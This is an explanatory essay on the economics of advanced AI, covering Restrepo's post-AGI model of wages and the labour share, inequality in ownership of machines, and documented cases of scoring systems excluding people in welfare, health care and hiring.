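*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what an economy looks like long after AGI arrives. It assumes that a finite amount of computing power, or "compute", can replicate any kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. This includes physical work, because the paper also assumes that computers can control whatever machinery the work needs.

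Restrepo divides work into two types. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited economic growth requires the amount or value of that work to grow without limit too. Producing energy and feeding people are probable examples. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both the amount and value of that work stay within bounds. Restrepo suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics might be supplementary.

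In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Suppose they produced all the energy and left all deliveries to human drivers. As compute grew, the supply of energy would grow but the number of drivers would not, so it would soon become worthwhile to use some of the compute for driving. Restrepo argues that comparative advantage, the principle that trading partners gain by specialising, would not protect the drivers, because a large enough partner does not specialise fully. It produces both goods, and its costs then set the price of each.

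Workers can still earn money by saving compute. Restrepo defines a worker's compute-equivalent units as the amount of compute needed to replicate the most computationally demanding work she can do. Once machines can do all bottleneck work, total output is:

output = A × (machine compute + compute-equivalent units of workers) + leftover supplementary work

Here A is the output from one extra unit of compute. The middle term covers workers who compete with machines, and the last term covers people who do supplementary work that machines do not take over.

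Suppose a unit of compute produces 2 dollars' worth of output an hour, and it takes five units to do a surveyor's work. Her wage is then 10 dollars an hour. If the economy acquires a hundred times as much compute, it becomes nearly a hundred times richer, but her wage stays the same because replacing her still costs 10 dollars an hour. Additional computers could make her more productive before AGI, but in Restrepo's limit state she adds the same amount however many computers there are.

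In Restrepo's model, even supplementary work such as pottery can pay no more than the cost of the compute that could replace the worker. If a potter's wage rose above that cost, replacing her would save money, so people keep making pottery only while their wages stay low enough.

General improvements in AI software threaten a worker's wage less than improvements specific to her occupation. If better software halves the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute produces twice as much, and the surveyor still earns 10 dollars. If it improves only surveying, two and a half units can replace her, and her wage falls to 5 dollars unless she can do other work that takes more compute.

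### How small could the labour share become?

Restrepo derives an upper bound on the labour share from the same formula:

labour share ≤ human compute / (machine compute + human compute)

Human compute is the total of everybody's compute-equivalent units. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower estimate, eight billion people perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second. If machine compute equals this, the labour share can be at most 50%. With ten times as much machine compute, the maximum is about 9%, and with a hundred times as much, it is about 1%. At the higher estimate for the brain, the same percentages would require a hundred times as much machine compute.

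These percentages describe the limit state and are not a forecast. Restrepo, relying on an estimate from 2023, puts the economy's peak computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, which is 80,000 times less than 8 × 10^25. With so little compute, the bound is almost 100% and therefore uninformative. Capacity would take about 16 years to grow 80,000-fold if it doubled every year, but about 44 years at the average pace of 1980 to 2007. It is also far from certain that replicating a job takes as much computing as a brain does, since a program that handles insurance claims does not have to do everything a claims handler's brain does.

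Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot earn less than they did before AGI, because if they did, they would be better off setting up a zone without AGI and producing what they used to produce. This limit applies to their total earnings, so the surveyor's wage could still fall while somebody else's rose by more. The argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs.

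### Why the two models disagree about wages

In Nordhaus's simulation, machines replace labour fairly easily but never perfectly, so what each worker adds becomes more valuable as machines multiply. In Restrepo's limit state, a machine can do exactly what the worker does, so the worker's wage cannot exceed the machine's cost. The same limit applies to human lawyers' wages when employers can buy Hanson's copied minds instead.

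The rule for wages in Nordhaus's model shows how much depends on the elasticity. Output per worker rises a thousandfold in each row:

| Elasticity | Rise in wages |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | About 250-fold |
| 2 | About 32-fold |
| 10 | About 2-fold |
| Infinite | None |

The last row corresponds to Restrepo's surveyor. AGI would by definition change the elasticity, so evidence that it is currently near 1 does not settle how wages would change under full automation.

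The models also differ on growth. In Nordhaus's model, the economy invests part of its output in more information capital, which accelerates growth. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, and output grows at the same rate. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute but does not explode. With compute growing at 20% a year and ideas becoming harder to find at a moderate rate (a value of 2 for the relevant parameter), output would grow at 30% a year.

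### Scarce land and energy

People in Restrepo's zone without AGI would need land and energy, and they would have to compete with everybody else to buy them. This could push wages below subsistence. Suppose a farmer grows ten loaves' worth of wheat a day on a rented plot and needs three loaves to live. At a rent of four loaves, she keeps six. Then a company that wants to cover the plot with solar panels for its data centre offers the landlord nine. If the farmer matches the offer, she keeps only one loaf, so she must either leave or starve. She grows as much wheat as before, but the plot is now more valuable in another use. Kulveit and colleagues had this kind of competition in mind when they described absolute disempowerment.

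Nordhaus's model cannot show this outcome because it combines every input other than information capital into "labour", so it does not separate the farmer's wages from her landlord's rent.

Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it did not, wages and rents combined would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a group, but it doesn't help a farmer who rents her land. The danger does not look imminent, at least globally. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive around 5% of income, and they see few signs of an increase. They expect that share to rise towards 100% only if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

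### The road to full automation

Restrepo's guarantee compares the final state with an economy that has no AI. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could gain from the first half of automation and lose from the second. They add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job.

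A small calculation shows how both claims can be right. Suppose an economy depends equally on many tasks that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). Its machines could do three times as much work as all its workers, but at first nobody knows how to use them. Without machines, output and total wages are both 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
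|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Up to the halfway point, machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. After that, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages lose all their gains by the time machines can do 75% of the tasks. Restrepo's guarantee holds, because wages never fall below 1. But a worker who started her career at the halfway point would see her pay fall by more than half while the economy's output rose by a third.

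More machines would delay the fall in wages but make it much steeper. In the same calculation, with enough machines to do 99 times the work of the whole workforce, total wages peak at about 30 times their starting level when machines can do 90% of the tasks. They are back at their starting level when machines can do 99%. High wages during rapid automation would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe.

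The speed of the fall depends on what limits automation. Restrepo considers two extreme cases. If compute is scarce, machines take over a task only when that becomes cheap enough, and total wages rise smoothly, though some workers suffer temporary losses. If software is scarce, firms have spare compute and automate a task as soon as somebody finds out how. Wages then jump up and down, and when firms automate the last task a group of workers can do, that group's pay drops at once. A real economy would probably contain both cases, with compute limiting automation in some occupations and software limiting it in others.

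### Reasons to doubt the limit

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute can grow as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvements in the performance of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have compensated for a lot, improving language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. They too eventually reach theoretical limits. If both chips and algorithms stopped improving, twice the compute would cost about twice as much.

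Even feasible automation can be a bad investment. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. These are mostly reasons to expect delay, but high costs could also affect the long-run outcome. If machines stay too expensive in many tasks, investment in compute could stop before machine compute far exceeds human compute. If machine compute stopped growing once it equalled human compute, the bound on the labour share would stay at 50%.

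Their other doubt is about work that customers want people to do. A robot could beat any sprinter over 100 metres, but few fans would watch it, because they care about human effort. Restrepo accepts that some work involves a human touch but thinks enough compute can make up for its absence. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far superior AI doctor because it lacked that touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where most people mainly want to get well. It is much weaker for sport, because more compute can't supply the human effort that fans care about.

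Thompson and colleagues accept that an economy could grow forever without automating sport. But the labour share depends on how people spend their extra income. If households always spent a fifth of their income on things only people could provide, and most of that money went to the performers and carers, the labour share would settle not far below 20%. Spending does shift towards healthcare, entertainment and education as people become richer, and Restrepo's assumption of constant returns to scale leaves out such shifts. But people might be happy to buy many of these services from machines. A few famous athletes could also collect most of the money that went to humans, so a stable labour share would not guarantee work for everyone else.

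### Who owns the machines

In Restrepo's limit state, a household's income depends mostly on what it owns. Suppose 100 households each earn 40,000 dollars a year from work, in an economy whose machines earn their owners 6 million. Compute then grows sixteenfold, and the machines earn 96 million. The income of a household that owns 1% of the machines rises from 100,000 dollars to a million, while a household that owns none still gets 40,000. Nobody's wage has fallen, but labour's share of total income has dropped from 40% to 4%.

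The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that wealth tends to become more concentrated because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages. Once machines replace labour completely, accumulation no longer has these effects. Without strong redistribution, they expect almost everything to belong eventually to those who are richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, and above all to those who save the most.

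Trammell and Patel's figures suggest that the United States would enter full automation already very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel think that full automation could push the coefficient for income to around 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

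Owning a house would help less than many people expect. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but a cheap house does nothing to produce chips, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people rather than from the land itself. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But Trammell and Patel doubt that the very rich would want ordinary family homes around Kansas City, so people who live in one might at least be able to keep it.

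Small investors may also be unable to invest in the most valuable companies. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when someone with a few thousand dollars can't afford to examine them as a large investor can. Over time, small differences in returns lead to large differences in wealth. If one fortune grows at 30% a year and another of the same size at 25%, the first is seven times larger after 50 years.

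A similar problem arises between countries. Poor countries have often caught up by importing machines and know-how that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with observing that this stops working when machines can easily replace labour. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its initial capital per person. Oil or minerals might help a few countries, but foreigners may own much of that wealth, as in South Africa, where they own about half of the natural resources.

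The essay quickly attracted critics. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, discusses its claims that the labour share will go to zero and that, when that happens, a global progressive tax on capital will be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He complains that he kept losing track of the parts of the argument, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and how much investment returns differ.

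If an economy produces 100 and workers receive 20, the owners seem to receive 80. But if the owners have to spend 50 on replacing worn-out machines, they have only 30 left, and workers receive 40% of what people can spend or save. Subtracting replacement costs makes a period of partial automation look less unequal, though it makes no difference once wages are close to zero. Trammell and Patel concede that AI could narrow the gap in returns between rich and poor investors, for instance by making it easier to pool small savings, but they think the gap is unlikely to disappear.

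A small share of a very large economy can be worth a lot. Somebody with 10,000 dollars in an index fund might receive 200 dollars a year in dividends. If dividends grew a hundredfold, she would receive 20,000 dollars a year and might live comfortably, even as billionaires pulled further ahead of her. Her neighbour with no shares would receive nothing from that growth. Whether people own some shares or none could therefore matter more for absolute poverty than the gap between small and large shareholders.

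Power is harder to spread in this way. Thompson and colleagues warn that great inequality between workers and the shareholders of AI companies could give the shareholders overwhelming political power, and that workers might then be paid less than their work is worth. In that case, the neighbour would have no dividends, less than the market wage and little influence over the laws that decide who may own what. The models of Nordhaus and Restrepo exclude such underpayment because they assume competitive markets.

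## How do AI systems already in use exclude people?

Organisations can exclude people long before machines can do all work. A hospital, benefits office or recruiter needs only a program that scores people and a rule for acting on the score. The best-documented cases follow a similar sequence of steps, each of which can look reasonable to the staff responsible for it.

### How a score becomes an exclusion

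An organisation often cannot measure what it wants to know. A benefits office wants to know who is cheating, but its records show only whom its investigators caught. Developers therefore build the system around a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples. Policing software predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely officers watch each neighbourhood, and hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings, which partly reflect the supervisors' prejudices.

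A proxy is usually less accurate for some people than for others, so the system makes more mistakes about them. A two-year gap in a CV may mean that one applicant lost interest in work and another had cancer. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Poor Dutch is weak evidence of fraud, since many people speak it poorly because they grew up elsewhere.

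Somebody has to choose the score above which people are investigated, interviewed or given a place in a programme, so a small difference in score can decide what happens to a person near that threshold. Lowering the threshold for suspected fraud catches more fraud, but it also means more honest people are accused.

People have to know that a program scored them before they can challenge the result. Many job applicants do not know when employers use AI, and experts quoted in CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* give this as one reason few have sued. Benefit claimants usually find out, because their payments stop, but they then have to collect documents and wait for a decision without the money. A study summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased trust in AI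 among benefit recipients.

Finally, the organisation stores its decisions and may train the next system on them. This is a particular problem in hiring, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have been good at the job. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a way round this using the recruitment records of a large American company. A conventional algorithm trained on past outcomes picked better candidates than the company's screeners did, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A version that deliberately gave some chances to applicants about whom it had little data improved both quality and diversity, so employers willing to experiment can avoid the problem.

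### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them commit fraud. A system that catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants will flag 1,140 people, of whom 980 are innocent. Because there are 49 honest claimants for every fraudster, even a modest error rate among the honest produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

Suppose 2,000 of the claimants belong to a minority with the same fraud rate as the rest, but the system makes more mistakes about them.

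| | Minority | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudsters | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 32 | 128 | 160 |
| Honest claimants | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 294 (15%) | 686 (8.75%) | 980 (10%) |

The minority makes up 20% of claimants but 30% of those wrongly flagged. The overall error rate is still 10%, so an office that checks only that rate will not notice the disparity.

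A stricter threshold reduces the harm but misses more fraud. If the system flagged 2% of honest claimants and caught only half of the fraudsters, it would wrongly flag 196 people instead of 980, but miss 100 fraudsters instead of 40. Two-thirds of the people it flagged would still be innocent.

These mistakes can corrupt the next system if investigations don't correct them. If investigators clear every innocent person, recorded fraud is 1.6% in both groups. But if one in ten of the innocent people flagged fails to clear her name, because she missed a letter or lost a receipt, recorded fraud rises to about 3.1% in the minority and 2.5% among the others. A model trained on those records would rate the minority about a quarter more likely to commit fraud, although the true rates are identical. A difficult appeals process therefore harms both the people who go through it and the people the next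 model scores.

### Health-care scores in the United States

Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the inputs, predictions and goal of a commercial algorithm in real use, which outside researchers rarely get. American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm was machine learning in the broad sense, a statistical model that learned from past insurance claims, and it did not use race.

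The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The programme automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

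The algorithm used predicted cost as a proxy for health. Its cost predictions were accurate, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The paper points to barriers to care such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust and discrimination. A patient who never sees a specialist adds no specialist costs, so the algorithm rates them as healthier.

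To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by counting chronic conditions, so a hospital that defined need differently would get a different figure. But the blood tests also showed worse diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same score.

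Human review did little to correct the scores, even though the doctors saw extra information about each patient. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 18.3% expected if enrolment within each band of scores had been random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The researchers also trained new models on different proxies. When the model predicted cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The switch hardly affected how well the model found patients with avoidable emergency and hospital costs. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for almost 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. A new proxy combining health and cost reduced the measured bias by 84%.

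### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Similar scoring was part of a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials manually reviewed applications with high scores, but the system gave them no reason for the score.

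Lighthouse Reports says the algorithm played a leading role in the scandal. That fairly describes how suspicion fell on many families, but much of the damage came from ordinary rules and human decisions. Officials treated entitlement as all or nothing, so a mother who had received 10,000 euros might have to repay all of it if she could not prove that she had paid a small contribution of her own. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childcare agency. For years, appealing did not help much because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading until 2019.

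With a better model, fewer innocent families would have entered this process, but those who did would still have faced ruin over a missing receipt. The government later promised victims at least 30,000 euros each, but some families had already lost their homes or jobs by the time the money came.

Australia's robodebt scheme shows that a system can exclude people without machine learning. Its central rule spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported. A student might earn 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and correctly claim benefits in the second half, when she earns nothing. The calculation would show 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden 13,000 dollars. Bircan and Özbilgin blame inadequate human oversight for the erroneous debt notices, but the rule itself was wrong for anyone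 with irregular earnings, and more oversight would have helped only if someone had been willing to drop the rule.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam knew this history and tried to do better. From 2021 the city worked on Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate further. It calculated a risk score from municipal records, including addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims. Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine-learning model that lets people see how much each factor adds to a score. The city left out obvious demographic factors such as nationality.

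When the developers tested an early version, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. They reweighted the training examples, and the gap shrank. The city then tried the corrected model on live applications. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often too, so the correction had partly moved the problem from one group to another. The city scrapped the system.

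Amsterdam's system is a more interesting failure than the childcare affair because the people involved were careful. The Pulitzer Center, which republished the 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, notes that officials followed emerging best practice and spent a vast amount of time and money. In the pilot, the system was still neither fair nor effective. The evidence is public because the city gave the reporters several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

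Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In the worked example, both groups had the same fraud rate, so a good enough system could treat them equally in every respect. Suppose instead that 4% of the minority and 2% of the others commit fraud, and that in both groups the system catches 80% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. Then 75% of the people it flags in the minority are innocent, compared with 86% of those it flags among the others. To make a flag equally reliable in both groups, the city would have to accept different error rates, for instance by wrongly flagging a larger share of honest people in the minority. The city faces this choice with any model that is less than perfect. The choice is political, and it depends on true fraud rates that nobody knows in practice.

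Scrapping a biased model helps applicants only if the people who then make the decisions are less biased. Mark writes in *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* that the caseworkers Amsterdam's model would have replaced were similarly biased. The source is a post on a conference speaker's blog, so the claim needs better confirmation.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading court case about hiring software is still undecided. Derek Mobley says employers using tools from Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). The lawsuit, begun in 2023, alleges discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages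 a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features at issue. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants recruiters might want to reconsider. Workday's filing refers to the data they were trained on, so at least part of this is machine learning, though outsiders know little about how each feature works.

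In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did so. In June 2026 she let most of the newer claims proceed, including the claim that the software rejects people because of "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify much broader classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the collective age claim. She has set a hearing for 9 March 2027.

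The two sides disagree about whether the case concerns one system or thousands of separate decisions. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs argue that the tools rely on historical hiring data and apply common screening logic across employers. If so, one court could settle whether they discriminate. Workday replies that two different companies built the three features and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

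Workday's point that is hardest for the plaintiffs to answer is that they may not know whether its AI scored them. Their declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that the software was responsible. The matching outcomes don't rule out an effect, though, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway. A court would need to compare rejection rates for similar applicants with the features on and off.

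That comparison is hard to make with the available evidence. The data that the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, according to Bot Mutiny. Workday says that it tests its products rigorously for bias, but Law360 reports that a judge ruled the test data protected by attorney-client privilege, so the company does not have to hand them over. Workday also says that its technology looks only at qualifications and never at race, age or disability. The health-care algorithm did not look at race either, so this assurance, even if true, would not rebut the claim of disparate impact.

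No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The case may also be decided on legal questions that have little to do with the software. In January, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, according to HR Dive.

### Language models as recruiters

Researchers can test general-purpose language models more easily than Workday's products, because anyone can send them invented CVs that differ only in the name. An, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with about 361,000 CVs and five models in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*. Among equally qualified candidates, the models scored women slightly higher than men, and Black men lower than White men. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of passing by about one to three percentage points.

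Human employers show this bias too. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies and found that a distinctively Black name reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. The two studies measure different outcomes, so comparing them cannot show whether people or models are more biased, but the models' bias does not seem to be on a different scale.

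The direction of hiring bias varies with the model and the test. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that models that rank documents by similarity favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. But *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that newer chat models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. That bias appeared when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name and an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. Telling the models to be fair did not reliably remove it, but altering their internal representations of race and gender reduced it to below 2.5% in every case.

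An employer therefore can't rely on a simple test that finds no bias, since adding a few lines about company culture may change the result. The employer also can't infer from one study which group its own system will disadvantage.

Language models can disadvantage job applicants in ways that have no obvious counterpart among human recruiters. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models tend to favour CVs they wrote themselves. In their simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Someone who can't afford the right subscription, or doesn't know she needs it, could lose out whatever her race or sex.

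Companies often answer these worries by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. Professional recruiters with something at stake might be more careful than the participants in this online experiment, but the hospital doctors also had something at stake and corrected very little.

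In a more encouraging study, *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, and roughly half as many reported gender discrimination. Fewer reports do not necessarily mean less discrimination, and the AI only conducted the interviews. But it asked everyone similar questions, which may be one of the easier ways to make hiring fairer.

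### Does AI extend an older kind of exclusion?

Several critics think that searching for biased models misses the main problem. In *Automating Inequality*, the political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2018) compares digital welfare systems to nineteenth-century poorhouses, which made help so unpleasant that people would avoid asking for it. After Indiana automated its welfare applications, the state denied more than a million of them in three years, many for "failure to cooperate", which could mean one missing signature. Eubanks also studied a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores reports of child neglect using records of public services. These records include a poor family's visits to a public clinic but not a rich family's visits to a private therapist.

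In *Race After Technology*, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019) uses the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while appearing neutral or even progressive. In a commentary on the health-care study, she objected to describing Black patients as people who cost less, arguing that the health system spends less on them because it values them less. She thought the proxy was a problem because it reflected the history of American medicine quite accurately.

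In *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, McQuillan (2023) argues that AI scales up cruelties that bureaucracies already commit, by spreading through institutions what Hannah Arendt called thoughtlessness, the failure to question instructions or consider their consequences. He thinks AI's real product is insecurity, both for people who fear losing their jobs to it and for those whose benefits depend on an automated decision.

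The Dutch and Australian cases fit this argument well. In both, the state already distrusted benefit claimants, and automation let it act on that distrust against far more of them. McQuillan overreaches when he calls AI's social benefits speculative and its harms proven. The interview experiment found a measurable benefit, and a corrected health algorithm would direct extra nursing to sicker people. His claim that nothing in AI borders on intelligence has also become much harder to defend since 2023, but his argument about institutions does not depend on that claim, since robodebt required no intelligence.

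The best reply is that software is easier to inspect and correct than people. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the health-care study and a 2004 experiment with invented CVs, made this case in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019). The CV experiment found that applicants with typically White names received 50% more callbacks, but it could not identify which managers were biased or how to change them. With the health algorithm, the researchers could run the same patients' data through different versions, find the cause of the bias and test a fix. It is hard to test a caseworker this way, because she would probably notice if she received the same file twice with only the name changed.

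This is right about what is technically possible, but an outsider needs access before she can audit anything. Obermeyer and colleagues had the predictions and separate medical records against which to check them, and the manufacturer cooperated. Amsterdam published its models. The plaintiffs against Workday have neither ages nor the company's own bias tests. An error in software also reaches much further before anyone corrects it. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people in her own caseload, while a bad proxy can affect every hospital that buys the product. (Legal duties to test high-risk systems could narrow this gap, and a later section takes them up.)

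Changing the proxy successfully would still answer only part of Benjamin's objection. More Black patients would pass the threshold for extra help, but the programme would still automatically identify only the top 3%, so every patient who moved up would displace another. The new proxy would also do nothing about the missed appointments and untreated illnesses that had made Black patients appear inexpensive to treat.

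## Who has gained and who has lost from AI at work so far?

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, and most people in the most affected occupations have kept their jobs and pay. Young people looking for a first job in fields such as programming and customer service are the most likely to have lost out. Employers can shut people out by no longer advertising the jobs they would have applied for, but economists disagree about how much of young people's difficulty finding work comes from AI.

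### How inequality can rise without unemployment

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks, some for machines and some for people. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they describe how automation pulls wages in opposite directions. Workers lose the tasks that machines take over, which is the displacement effect. But production also becomes cheaper, so the economy grows and demand rises for the tasks people still do, which is the productivity effect. Firms also invent tasks that did not exist before, such as checking a chatbot's answers, and this reinstates some of the lost demand for labour. Total wages follow from a simple identity:

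total wages = output × labour share

When machines take over workers' tasks, the share of income that goes to labour falls. New tasks for workers raise that share, and higher productivity raises output. Automation hurts workers most when the machine is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, because they lose the task and output hardly grows.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and new tasks added only 0.35%. They infer both effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries rather than by counting tasks, so anything else that moved those shares would distort the estimates.

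Even when total wages don't fall, some workers can lose a lot. Suppose customers divide their spending equally among ten tasks. Forty clerks can do only the four clerical tasks, and sixty other workers can do only the remaining six. Machines then take over two of the clerical tasks, and output rises by a fifth. Later, firms invent two new tasks and, for simplicity, output stays the same.

| | Output | Pay per clerk | Pay per other worker | Machine owners |
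|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Machines do two clerical tasks | 1,200 | 6 | 12 | 240 |
| Two new tasks, which clerks can't do | 1,200 | 5 | 13.3 | 200 |
| Two new tasks, which only clerks can do | 1,200 | 10 | 10 | 200 |

Nobody is unemployed in any row. Total wages are 1,000 in both of the last two rows, but in one of them the clerks earn half what they used to. New tasks help displaced workers only if those workers can do them.

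In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50% and 70% of the changes in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016 to automation. The groups that lost out were mostly those that specialised in routine work in industries that automated quickly. Average unemployment was no higher at the end of that period than at the beginning.

All 40 clerks keep their jobs because their pay can fall. If employers could not cut pay below 10, the 240 they spend on clerical work would cover only 24 clerks, and the other 16 would have to leave. Employers that preferred not to dismiss anyone could instead stop hiring clerks until enough had retired.

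### A 19% gap for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that something like that last possibility has happened in the United States. The researchers use monthly records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a constant set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

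Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% is the gap between these groups, since 89 is 19% lower than 110 when employment in November 2022 is set to 100. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

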